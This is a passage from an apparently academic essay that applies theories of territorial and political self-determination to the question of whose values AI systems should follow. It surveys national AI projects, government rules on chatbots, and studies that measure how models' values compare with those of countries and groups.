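Waldron (2010), in *Two Conceptions of Self-Determination*, distinguished two readings of the right of peoples. On the first, the right belongs to groups with a common identity, such as nations. On the second, which Waldron prefers, it belongs to the inhabitants of each territory, who may work out their own constitution, politics and laws without interference from outside. The reasoning goes back to Immanuel Kant. Miller, in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, reconstructs much of it before attacking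 it, and Waldron (2011), in *The Principle of Proximity*, supplies the last two steps:

1. People who live near one another cannot avoid dealing with one another, and they will quarrel over land, water and much else.
2. Without a common authority, each of them judges his own case, and nobody has a firm obligation to respect anyone else's claim to a field.
3. They therefore have a duty to live under a common legal order. Kant thinks that neighbours may force a holdout to join, so consent plays no part.
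4. Law can regulate occasional disputes between distant people, but neighbours have so many disputes, of so many kinds, that they need a dense body of law and a state to run it.
5. People should therefore form political communities with those who live close by, especially those they would otherwise fight, and not only with people whose language or religion they share.

Suppose a Dutch-speaking landlord in Brussels and his Moroccan-born tenant disagree about a deposit, and each asks a chatbot for advice. If each chatbot follows the norms of its user's culture, both men may become more confident that they are right. A common value target for everyone in Brussels would at least give them the same account of what a deposit is for and who settles the dispute. This argument is weaker where disputes are unlikely, and it gives no reason why the two men should get the same advice about prayer or poetry.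 It mainly supports a common value target for systems that residents must share, such as those in courts, schools and hospitals.

Proximity also comes in degrees. Miller imagines a world of small islands, far apart, where everyone could see which people had to share a state. In the real world, settlement and trade cross most borders, and a resident of Strasbourg may have more to do with Germans across the river than with Bretons. *Putting proximity in its place* (2020) concedes that proximity, being a matter of degree, cannot divide the world into peoples or territories, and defends it only as an ideal to guide them. In practice, then, a developer who adopted the territorial account would take its list of units from the present map, which would be convenient, although armies set many of the borders on it.

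### Annexation and benign empire

Waldron argues that Portuguese rule in Mozambique, British rule in Ireland and Ottoman rule in Palestine were wrong under the territorial principle. Miller replies that we must first know that Mozambique was a territory of its own and not a distant district of Portugal. Waldron cannot appeal to Mozambican culture, so Miller looks for some other feature that the three cases share. Separation by sea cannot be that feature, because then Athens would have no right to govern Crete, and Palestine lay in the middle of a continuous land empire. Lack of democracy does not fit Ireland, which elected 105 of the 707 members of the British parliament in 1918. The Irish were a minority there, but so were the inhabitants of any English region.

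Waldron himself asks why an empire could not supply the laws that neighbours need. He answers that it could, but not respectfully, because the people who have the disputes may have their own view of how to solve them. Miller finds this a little mysterious. People who share only a location need not share a view, and once the empire has gone, a local majority may impose its solutions on a minority, which is not obviously more respectful.

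The same problem arises for AI. Suppose a Californian company supplies Kenya's courts and clinics with a system that speaks Swahili and Luo, applies Kenyan law and treats everyone fairly. Kenyans then have the common rules that Kant's argument requires. Anyone who still objects to the company choosing the system's values needs another reason, and respect is a better one than Miller allows. Two parties to a dispute can disagree about everything and still resent an arbitrator whom neither of them chose. But respect doesn't determine whether the company should have consulted Kenyans, East Africans or the people of Mombasa, and this is Miller's main complaint.

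### Buchanan's remedial view

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that an existing state may rule its territory if it does a credible job of protecting the basic human rights of the people there and respects those rights in the process. These rights include life, subsistence, due process, and freedom of expression and association. He thinks a group may secede without the state's consent only as a remedy for grave injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* lists three injustices that qualify: large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and persistent violation of an agreement that gave the group autonomy. The Baltic republics, which left the Soviet Union in 1991, were taking back territory it had unjustly annexed.

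Requiring a weighty reason for unilateral secession makes sense because such secession often leads to mass violence. The requirement also gives a state that wants to keep its territory an incentive to behave well. Buchanan treats self-government within a state as a separate question, so he can be generous about it.

Applied to AI, his view would let a reasonably just state decide which values shared systems on its territory should serve. A dissatisfied region would have to seek more say within that arrangement. The third kind of injustice could still arise in a place like Greenland, which runs its own schools under its autonomy arrangement with Denmark. If Danish ministers kept installing a tutoring system there with values chosen in Copenhagen, Greenlanders could fairly say that Denmark was breaking the agreement, though ideally the remedy would stop short of secession.

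Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, objects that Buchanan treats people only as "takers" of institutions, who benefit when the institutions are good. Late colonial governments often claimed to meet roughly his standard. After the First World War, the League of Nations had a commission that collected annual reports from the powers governing its mandates and publicised abuses. On Buchanan's view, if a colonial government had reformed itself enough, its subjects would have had no claim to govern themselves. Stilz expects most people to reject that conclusion. The same objection applies to an AI company that responds to every complaint about its authority by citing good safety scores.

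### Peoples formed by political cooperation

Stilz, a political theorist, thinks that people also have an interest in being the "makers" of their institutions. She asks readers to imagine that France had overthrown Libya's dictator in 2011, annexed the country, governed it justly, and given every Libyan full French political rights. A referendum in which France and Libya voted as one electorate would not have made this acceptable, because Libyans would have been only some 6 million in a pool of more than 70 million. They would each have had an equal vote but no separate say as a group. Stilz infers that annexation is wrong for some reason other than a lack of democracy.

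Her own explanation is that citizens keep a state going together by obeying its laws, paying taxes, voting and cooperating with officials, and that most do so willingly, as their part in a joint project. Albert Einstein reportedly regarded his state much like a life insurance company. Someone with that attitude would lose nothing if an equally just state took over, but people who value the joint project would lose something they had helped to make.

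On this view, a group has an interest in governing itself if it already cooperates politically through a state, a province or a broadly representative movement, if that cooperation can support institutions that protect basic rights, and if its members generally affirm the relationship under free conditions. A state founded on conquest can later meet these requirements. Stilz's example is Hawaii, where more than nine in ten voters backed US statehood about sixty years after American planters overthrew the queen. However, the ballot did not offer independence, which weakens the example.

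In *Territorial Justice in Israel/Palestine*, Moore (2020) similarly argues that a group is a people if a large majority of its members are committed to governing themselves together, and if they have the capacity to do so and a history of political cooperation, which can include a resistance movement. By this test, Israelis and Palestinians are two peoples, although they live on the same land and partly under the same institutions. Crimea's residents, by contrast, might be one people despite their cultural differences. *Territorial Conflict and Territorial Rights* gives a qualified defence of a "Crimean people" based on a shared history of autonomous institutions, but finds little legal justification for the region's secession and absorption into Russia.

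Miller thinks that these theories either favour groups that already have states or turn into a theory based on choice. In her earlier work Stilz held that states create peoples, which did little for groups that had never had a state. She now gives weight to whether people affirm their state, and Miller sees no principled way to stop any disaffected cluster of residents from seceding. He also doubts that distinctive political values hold such groups together. Norwegians and Swedes probably had much the same values when they separated in 1905, and Scottish political values hardly differ from those in the north of England. Miller concludes that national identity is what unites these groups.

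Stilz replies that Belgium, India and Canada each contain more than one national culture, yet their citizens cooperate willingly enough to count as peoples. She also distinguishes affirmation from individual consent. In her view, scattered anarchists have no claim, because they lack a territory and representative institutions, and because everyone has a duty to support some reasonably just state. Even a qualifying group's claim can be overridden, and autonomy may satisfy it. Stilz would look for majorities that last over repeated high-turnout votes.

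These requirements would prevent most of the fragmentation that Miller fears. But they also make political cooperation, rather than physical proximity, what unites a people, so Miller is right that Stilz has moved some way from Kant. The move is an improvement in the case of the Kenyan clinics, because Kenyans already run courts and a health service together, and a company that chooses the values of those services takes over part of their shared project.

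### One value target per jurisdiction

The territorial account would give each jurisdiction its own value target and let everyone who lives there help set it. Kurds in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria would each help set the target for their own country, and would be a minority in all four. Migrants would help set the target where they live, because they rent flats, use hospitals and get into disputes there like everyone else. They would have no say in the target for the country they left, however attached to it they remain.

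In Switzerland, the residents of the territory differ greatly from the electorate. More than a quarter of residents are foreign nationals, who cannot vote in federal elections, while some 800,000 Swiss citizens live abroad, and the adults among them can vote. A team that chose participants by residence would include a Portuguese nurse who works with a Swiss hospital's triage system every day and leave out a Swiss banker in Singapore, the opposite of what it would do if it used the federal electoral roll.

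Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, so if every resident had an equal say, Indians, Pakistanis and other migrants would outvote Emiratis on the values of Emirati public systems. Under Waldron's argument, this seems acceptable, since these people do live side by side. Moore's argument gives Emiratis a partial reply, because it requires a commitment to a shared political future, and many migrants come for a few years on a work permit. But the government largely decides who may stay, so it could keep people from being counted for decades by never letting them settle. A rule that counted people after a fixed period of residence would exclude tourists and others on short stays without giving the government that power.

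### A living constitution for Denmark

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose a procedure for writing the value target of a national model, with Denmark as their example. They argue that a country without its own document gets the norms of the large developers, who design their models for use everywhere and with no particular country's laws or democratic traditions in mind. The procedure works as follows:

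1. Drafters assemble a first version from existing material. For Denmark this includes a 2016 survey in which 300,000 Danes ranked values such as welfare, freedom and trust, along with professional ethics, Danish law and EU law. They treat the law as a minimum.
2. Anyone taking part can propose a provision or argue that an existing one is contested.
3. A committee deliberates and decides. It would ideally consist of model developers and citizens, and in the simulation a lottery picks the citizens.
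4. The committee marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. "Contested" means that the disagreement survives informed deliberation, concerns values and not facts, and belongs to a recognisable constituency. The committee then writes the minority's version into the document beside the majority's, with equal standing. An underdetermined provision leaves the matter open until someone deploys the model, for example because two countries' laws conflict.
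5. At scheduled reviews the committee reconsiders contested provisions, and it can promote a minority version to the main one.

The fourth step would have changed the outcome of Anthropic's 2023 experiment, where the filter removed both the statement that put the common good first and the one that put individual liberty first. A Danish committee could keep both. The model might then present the range of positions, follow the majority's version by default, or refer the question to a person. Beltoft and colleagues leave this important choice to training and deployment, so someone outside the committee will make it.

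Nobody has yet trained a model this way. Beltoft and colleagues tested the procedure in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. Honest members judged correctly 85% of the time whether a proposal was harmful, and malevolent members voted for harmful proposals 95% of the time. A run passed if at least 90% of the provisions in the document were harmless. When malevolent citizens tried to insert harmful provisions, at least 95% of runs passed until those citizens exceeded 55% of the population.

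This robustness comes largely from assuming that every developer is honest. A harmful proposal needs 25 votes to pass. With seats split evenly, the 25 developers supply about 4 by mistake and 25 malevolent citizens add about 24, so the proposal passes. If developers hold three quarters of the seats, the expected total falls to about 18 votes, and the simulated constitution stays sound however bad the citizens are. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the citizens' power. The simulation also labels each proposal as truly harmful or harmless, but residents often disagree about whether a provision on abortion or blasphemy is harmful.

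The proposal doesn't consistently define the collective by territory either. It refers mostly to citizens, and about a tenth of Denmark's residents are not citizens. Drawing the lottery from the population register instead of the electoral roll would make most of them eligible.

### National and regional models

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an AI model with open weights and documented training data, in September 2025. To handle controversial questions, the team wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" that draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus and multilingualism, and had a grader model score possible answers against it. The team also asked a small sample of Swiss residents about the charter's principles and found strong support. That is more consultation than most developers attempt, but the residents were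 responding to a list written by researchers, and few people anywhere would oppose a principle such as respectful communication.

Money may be less of an obstacle than it was. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Thomson Reuters, the legal-information and news company, worked with Imperial College London to retrain open-weight models from the Chinese Qwen family. The team, which had fewer than forty engineers and scientists, estimates that the final training run for the larger model cost under $450,000 and development as a whole about $40 million, an amount many governments could afford.

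Chen and colleagues also say that they aligned their models with custom constitutions at several stages of training. On their test of political neutrality, the larger Qwen model scored 51.5%, a version retrained mainly to change its values scored 85.3%, and the finished Thomson model scored 97.3%. So a later owner can apparently change much of what the first developer put in. But retraining for values also lowered the score on a robustness test from 66.7% to 42.2%, and Thomson recovered only to 60.3%. These are the developer's own tests, and a high neutrality score does not show that the model follows the values of any particular public.

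Other projects cover whole regions. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, develops SEA-LION for the languages of South-East Asia. Chile's national AI centre leads Latam-GPT, with partner institutions across Latin America. Models trained mainly on English text handle local languages and history badly, and both projects respond to that problem. But neither region has the common institutions that the territorial account requires. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations works by consensus among governments and has no parliament that can legislate for residents. Latin America has several regional bodies, but none governs Chileans and Guatemalans together the way a state governs its residents.

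This matters when a regional model needs a rule about speech. Thai law punishes insults to the king with up to 15 years in prison, while the Philippines has no king, so no single rule could follow both countries' political choices. A regional project can still provide a common base for each country to adapt, and a single country would struggle to collect as much text by itself. The European Union has a better claim to its own value target because its law binds residents directly and they live under an elected parliament, although the right to vote for that parliament also depends on citizenship.

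### Country versions of ChatGPT

A government can ask a large developer for a local version of an existing model instead of building its own. OpenAI has offered this since 2025 through its OpenAI for Countries programme, and has tested a version for students in Estonia that takes account of the national curriculum.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a localised version of ChatGPT may override only guidelines, the lowest level of rule, unless the law requires more. A country can change the language, tone and examples, but cannot have ChatGPT deny a famine. OpenAI also says that if the law forces it to leave something out, ChatGPT should tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

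By the standards of the territorial account, this is a small share of control, because Estonians can adjust only the lowest level of the document, and OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, writes the upper levels. The exception for legal compliance gives governments more control, but it lets any legislature restrict answers, whether or not it represents residents. An unelected ruler who passes a law may therefore be able to override OpenAI's limits, while an elected Estonian education minister who wants a different default must stay within them. The disclosure rule helps people living under such a ruler, since a user who knows that something is missing can look for it elsewhere, unless her government has blocked the other sources too.

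### Who speaks for the residents

In Switzerland a group of researchers spoke for the residents, and in the Danish proposal a committee would do so. Elsewhere governments have claimed the role. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party promotes twelve of these, including democracy, equality and patriotism. The measures also prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 specifies how to test for violations.

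On 23 July 2025, US President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion a dogma that models should not favour. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

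Both governments use their power to influence what models say about politics, and both present this as protecting the public. The Chinese measures cover nearly every chatbot that residents of China can lawfully use. The US order covers only what the government buys, so Americans remain free to use a chatbot that breaks both principles. The order could still affect them if developers find it cheaper to sell everyone the model they built for the government. Its idea of neutrality is also contestable, since calling one side's views dogma is itself a political position.

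American voters can elect a president who revokes the order, and a vendor can challenge it in court, but Chinese residents have no comparable way to replace the officials who wrote the measures. The ability to reverse the order does not make it an expression of American values, because the president signed it without a vote in Congress and millions of residents who are not citizens could not vote for him.

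National rules also affect models used abroad. The Chinese measures do not apply to a law firm in Toronto, but if the firm downloads a Qwen model, the developer of that model has to comply with them in China. The low neutrality score that Chen and colleagues measured may have other causes. Still, residents of one jurisdiction can easily end up using a model whose value target was influenced by another jurisdiction's government, and the territorial account gives them good reason to want that target changed.

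### Governments that do not answer to residents

The theories diverge when a government suppresses the people it claims to speak for. Waldron's principle gives the right to self-determination to the people of a territory, and he does not think that self-determination always requires democracy. A Chinese official could accept both points and tell foreign developers to stay out. But residents who are forbidden to discuss their constitution are hardly working out their own arrangements, so the principle gives the official no more authority than the foreign developers to decide which values AI systems should serve.

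For Buchanan, a state that does not protect basic rights, including free expression, loses its claim to rule, and presumably its claim to choose a chatbot's values. This standard would disqualify many governments. Moore notes that Stilz once named China, Iran, Sudan, Zimbabwe and North Korea as states that seem to fail even a basic human-rights test. Buchanan's view also makes it hard to say who should choose the chatbot's values while a state fails the standard.

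Stilz holds that people's support for their institutions has moral weight only if they can form and express opinions freely, which rules out support that comes from fear or indoctrination. A survey in which most residents approve of a state's AI rules therefore proves little if expressing disapproval is dangerous. AI makes this condition harder to satisfy. If residents get much of their information from chatbots that are forbidden to criticise the government, the values built into those chatbots help produce the approval that is supposed to justify them. On Stilz's view, a chatbot would have to give residents access to dissenting opinions before their agreement to its other values could count.

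Moore separates the people from the state, so a people keeps its claim even when its government is unjust. She worries that theories based on justice would have let a better-governed empire take over nineteenth-century Morocco. By the same reasoning, a bad government does not entitle a US company to build American values into a country's chatbots. If a people lacks the capacity to govern itself, Moore thinks outsiders should help it acquire that capacity. Stilz allows temporary foreign rule where local institutions would violate basic rights, but she wants an impartial international body, not the foreign ruler, to judge when that is so.

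Together, these views suggest that a foreign developer should keep the protections residents need to think and speak for themselves, refuse to help the government find its critics, and leave other matters as open as it can for residents to decide later. The government may respond by banning the system, which would leave residents with only the domestic alternatives. Whether a partly censored foreign model would have served them better is a practical question that none of these theories settles.

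### Sovereignty as a product

Governments that want control over AI mostly have to buy it from companies. NVIDIA sells chips for national data centres, cloud companies offer "sovereign" regions, and OpenAI offers to help build local infrastructure and provide a local version of ChatGPT. Critics call this sovereignty as a service. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* traced how the language of Indigenous claims came to be used in marketing. States face a similar risk, since they may pay for independence but end up tied to a supplier for longer.

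The Thomson project shows how far the meaning of "sovereign" has moved from the residents of a territory. Chen and colleagues define sovereign AI as an organisation's capability to build, deploy and govern its own use of AI. The definition does not mention residents, so a company can be fully sovereign in this sense while its customers and the public have no say. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even such an owner still depends on other firms for critical hardware and had no control over the data that went into the original Qwen model.

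Some purchases give residents more control without putting them in charge of the value target. Running a system on domestic servers can keep patients' records under domestic law, and a government that holds a model's weights can go on using it if the supplier withdraws. But a health ministry could own the building, the chips and a copy of the weights, and still have a triage system that ranks patients by rules its supplier wrote. To change that, the ministry would need the right to alter the rules and staff who can retrain and test the model, both of which a vendor can help with. It would also need a procedure that gives patients and other residents a say in the new rules.

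## Whether countries and cultures hold values in common

A health ministry that gained the power to rewrite its triage system's rules would still have to find out which rules its people want. Danes disagree with one another about values, as do Sámi people, and surveys show roughly how much. Yet people who apply the cultural and territorial accounts of whose values should count often talk as if a group had one set of values that a developer could look up, such as "Danish values" or "Sámi values".

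### What "a group's values" could mean

A group's values could be a summary of its members' views, such as the average or majority answer to a survey question. They could also be a position that the group adopts through its own procedures, such as a law or a constitution. Britain's Parliament suspended hanging for murder in 1965 and made the change permanent in 1969, but majorities in polls continued to support hanging for decades. If chatbots had existed in 1975, a developer who wanted one to reflect British values on the death penalty would have found that the law and majority opinion conflicted.

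An average can also misrepresent a divided group. If half of the group answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5, the average is 3, an answer nobody gave.

A summary of members' views can conflict with a group's adopted position even when the group decides by majority vote and everyone votes sincerely. Suppose a three-member school board must decide whether a homework chatbot should alert parents when a pupil mentions self-harm. The members agree that it should if, and only if, alerts make pupils safer and parents are entitled to know what their child has said.

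| Member | Do alerts make pupils safer? | Are parents entitled to know? | Should the chatbot alert them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Berg | Yes | No | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority's are not, because it accepts both reasons for alerts and rejects the alerts. The chatbot will alert parents if the board votes on the reasons and then applies its own test, but not if the board votes directly on the conclusion. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 he and Christian List proved that any procedure will sometimes leave the group with inconsistent or incomplete judgments if it allows every consistent combination of individual views, treats members alike, and settles each question by the same rule, based only on members' views on that question.

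AI developers face a similar choice. Raters who compare responses vote on conclusions, while the participants in Anthropic's 2023 experiment voted on principles. If Ahmed, Berg and Costa were the public, voting on conclusions would produce a chatbot that keeps quiet, and voting on principles would produce one that alerts parents. A developer using either method could truthfully say that it had followed the majority. Surveying the three members would not settle which developer is right, because that depends on how the board has chosen to decide.

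### How much people differ within groups

Most of the evidence concerns members' views. To measure how much a group's members have in common, statisticians split the variation in people's answers into two parts. Within-group variance measures how widely answers spread around each group's own average, and between-group variance measures how widely those averages spread around the overall average. The between-group share is:

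share = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

At 100%, all members of each group give the same answer. At 0%, the groups have the same average, so knowing someone's group does not help predict their answer.

Suppose two groups of equal size have average answers half a within-group standard deviation apart, which social scientists usually call a medium-sized gap. If the standard deviation is 1, each group's average lies 0.25 from the overall average. The between-group variance is then 0.25² = 0.0625, or about 6% of the total variance of 1.0625. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve, guessing a person's group from their answer will be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

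Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared countries using three datasets covering 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence as highly important. Only conformity values showed the pattern expected if each country had its own shared outlook. However, these priorities are abstract, and users will ask chatbots about specific cases. Two people can both prize autonomy and still disagree about whether a daughter may marry without her father's approval.

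Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) pooled 558 studies that used the framework of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores cultures on dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. About 80% of the variation in values lay within countries. The 20% between countries is not trivial, since two groups of equal size would have to differ by one standard deviation on average to produce that share. Still, they concluded that it may make more sense to speak of cultures of professions, or of rich and poor, than of cultures of countries.

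The cultural account faces the same problem, even though many countries contain several peoples. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017) looked at ethnic groups within 76 countries and found even smaller shares. Ethnicity did help to predict people's norms and attitudes, but differences between ethnic groups typically made up only 1% or 2% of a country's variation. A government that replaced its national chatbot with one for each ethnic group would therefore leave nearly all of the disagreement inside the new units. It would need another reason for the change, such as language or past mistreatment.

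Religion also matters. White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021) used answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries and found that people who share a religious tradition and level of commitment are more alike than people who don't, both within and between countries. This held when they left out questions about religion. Non-religious people in different countries also resembled one another. Country was still the stronger predictor, so the study doesn't support replacing national models with Catholic and Muslim ones. But it suggests that a devout Catholic in Poland may share with one in the Philippines some views that her secular neighbour rejects.

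### When small shares hide large differences

An average over many survey questions can hide a few on which countries differ widely. In a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, 94% of Swedes but only 7% of Nigerians said that society should accept homosexuality. If the two groups are of equal size, about 76% of the variation on this question lies between them. A developer who relied on the finding that most variation lies within countries would badly misjudge how people in Sweden and Nigeria would react to the same answer.

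A modest gap between two groups' averages can also make extreme views much more common in one group than in the other. Take the two groups whose averages lie half a standard deviation apart, and suppose that people want to jail blasphemers only if they score at least two standard deviations above the lower group's average. About 2.3% of the lower group and 6.7% of the higher group would hold that view, a nearly threefold difference.

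Small differences also add up. If two groups differ by half a standard deviation on each of 40 unrelated questions, someone who sees all 40 answers can identify a person's group about 94% of the time. Real answers are related to one another, which lowers the figure, but a culture can still be a recognisable pattern even if no single answer reveals it. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews this debate and notes that Akaliyski and colleagues defend nations as powerful cultural units with a stronger effect than demographic differences or shared religion.

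So the low shares are compatible with real national cultures. But a value target has to guide a model on particular questions, and on each of those 40 questions the two groups' answers would overlap by about 80%, so recognising a person as Danish is not enough to know what she thinks about assisted dying.

### Comparing models with countries

Researchers have tried to measure whose values language models express, mostly by giving them the surveys that people take. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models Hofstede's 24-question survey. They ran it 50 times without specifying a country, and 50 times for each of six countries they told the model to represent. They added up the gaps between the model's scores and the published national scores on six dimensions.

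With no country specified, five of the eight models came closest to the United States. DeepSeek-V3.1, made by a Chinese company, was the closest, with a total gap of 52 points. DeepSeek's models were on average more than 40 points away from China on each dimension. Naming a country moved seven of the eight models closer to the six countries overall. But when told to be French, all eight ended up closer to the United States than to France.

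GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, both made by American companies, scored closest to Iran. Nothing obvious in their training would explain this. On 10 of the 24 questions, the average answers hardly varied across models and countries, so a dimension's score often depended on one or two questions. A survey this short can easily place a model near a country for reasons that have little to do with the country.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models represented different countries, their answers were similar to one another, near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension, and markedly different from real survey results. A model that always answers in the middle will seem well aligned with a moderate country, even though it has not adapted to any country. The study therefore uses a score that also accounts for how far a model's answers for a country differ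 from the global average.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, cast doubt on using surveys to compare models' values with those of different countries. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They changed only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A study that listed "strongly agree" first might therefore place a model near a different country than a study that listed it last.

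They also tried to steer the models towards each country. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers differed from people's answers about six times as much, on average, as people's answers differed between countries. A prompt that software had tuned on half of the real answers cut this to about twice as much. Brazilians' or Germans' answers would therefore have been a better guide to what Indonesians think than those of a model asked to answer as an Indonesian.

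Khan and colleagues also sorted 65 countries into clusters using all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then tried to recover those clusters using fewer. When they used only one or two dimensions, the result was close to random, both for the real national scores and for the models' imitations of them. So a developer who learns that a country is individualistic can't safely infer where it stands on tradition or hierarchy.

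A further experiment shows how much a finding can depend on the options offered. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues obtained a similar ranking when the model had to choose between countries, but when they added the option "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. They allow that results from surveys of models may hold in narrow circumstances. Newer models may also answer more consistently. But before claiming that a model has "American values", researchers need to check that the result stays the same when the options are reordered, and few studies do.

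### Groups inside the country

Wightman and colleagues asked whether a person's country matters more than her education, income, religion and other characteristics. They used the European Social Survey of 2023–24, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put 47 questions about values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and used each model's most common answer. For each question they scored how close a person was to a model:

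score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

If a model answers 2 on a five-point scale and a pensioner in Sofia answers 4, her score for that question is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Her overall score is the average over the questions that all ten models answered.

The models were closest to people in Sweden and furthest from people in Bulgaria, with a gap of about 0.09. No other characteristic produced a gap that large. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims, and people who found it easy to live on their household's income scored about 0.04 higher than those who found it very hard. Better-educated and less religious people also scored higher. Part of this pattern may be because several questions were about gender equality and same-sex couples, and most models either support equal rights on these topics or decline to answer.

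Differences between countries barely shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to match the whole sample on wealth, religiosity and other characteristics. They did this to check whether Sweden, for example, might score higher simply because Swedes are richer and less religious. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in people's scores, depending on the model, which was at least as much as all 15 personal characteristics together. Country and personal characteristics combined explained more than either did alone, but less than half of the variation for every model.

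These percentages describe how close people are to a model, not how much they agree with one another. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, people who answer 1 and 5 get the same score. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest overall score, often chose the midpoint, which is never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer. These midpoint answers may therefore account for part of its apparent closeness to Europeans. The choice of questions also mattered, since country explained much less for most models on a subset of 21 questions about personal values, such as the importance of tradition or adventure. That fits Fischer and Schwartz's finding that people in different countries have similar abstract priorities.

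### Individuals who don't fit their group

If a developer accepts the cultural account and lets each user state her background, the model might treat her as a typical member of her group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs. Seven models predicted each person's answers to 55 questions, first with no information about her and then with a profile listing her age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.

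The profiles made the predictions more accurate for five of the seven models, but they also pulled the predictions towards the typical answers of each person's demographic group. Zhong and colleagues counted how often a model's prediction for a person was closer to those typical answers than the person's own answers were. When they replaced the prediction with the answers of a randomly chosen group member, this happened about half the time. It happened for 81% of people with GPT-5.1 and 83% with the largest Qwen model. One smaller Qwen model became less accurate with the profiles, but its predictions were still closer to the typical answers for 69% of people.

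Some of this is what any good forecaster would do. If all you know about a woman is that she is a 45-year-old teacher in Asia, your safest guess is close to the usual answer for such people, and guesses made this way vary less than real people's answers. The harm comes when a system acts on the guess. A model that assumes a Kurdish user wants a traditional answer about marriage would serve the average Kurd at the expense of the woman who is asking because she disagrees with her family.

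Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profiles with short conversations about careers or investments. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 81% to 32%, and the rates of all the other models fell too. The researchers see this as a reason to have assistants learn from a user's own history instead of demographic labels. However, GPT-5.1's predictions were less accurate with the conversations than with no information, so moving away from the group's typical answers did not bring it closer to the individual's. A short conversation about a pension plan may give a model little information about a user's views on abortion.

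Models can also exaggerate how much a whole country agrees. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that infers a group's shared answers from the pattern of agreement among its members. It gives more weight to people whose answers resemble everyone else's and estimates how much of the variation a single shared outlook explains. They applied it across ten countries and twelve subjects, first to real respondents and then to ten models asked to represent each country.

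The models agreed with one another more than people did on religion, corruption, and science and technology. Their consensus usually matched the public's on religion and corruption, but on science and technology it did so on fewer than half of the questions. A government that asked such models what its citizens think about science could therefore get confident but mostly wrong answers. On happiness in the less ethnically diverse countries, the models lacked the clear consensus that people had.

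The ten models compare poorly with a country's population, since five belong to the Qwen family and may agree because of similar training. Pothugunta and Lalor also sorted countries into "single-culture" and "multi-culture" by ethnic diversity. Desmet and his co-authors' finding suggests that ethnic diversity is a poor measure of how much people's values differ. This may be one reason the models' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

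### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Anthropologists have long objected to the assumption that each country has a single culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 well-known tests of how language models handle culture and found that several make this assumption. SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as a sign of "Middle Eastern culture", which misplaces an Arabic speaker who grew up in Marseille. Several tests also treat the majority's answer as the correct one, so a model loses marks for an answer that a large minority would give.

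AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as one layer among others, alongside local communities and diasporas. They also want test designers to record where members of a community disagree and to let communities say which disagreements matter. That would help a developer working with the Santa Clara Pueblo, for instance, whose members disputed the rule about children of mixed marriages. But this approach is expensive, and someone still has to decide which communities to consult.

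*Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) argues that cultural alignment is a property of individual interactions, not of a model, because whether a response fits a culture depends on what a particular user meant. The paper borrows the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a wink and a twitch, which are the same movement but mean different things. It recommends that developers choose a narrow context and study how people there use the system.

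This is good advice for a hospital that wants its chatbot to address elderly patients politely. It is less helpful to a people that wants to set a value target, because they would need to know in advance how the model will behave in general. A parliament can't approve millions of conversations one at a time, but it could adopt general rules and ask for field studies of how the model applies them.

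### Deciding together without agreeing

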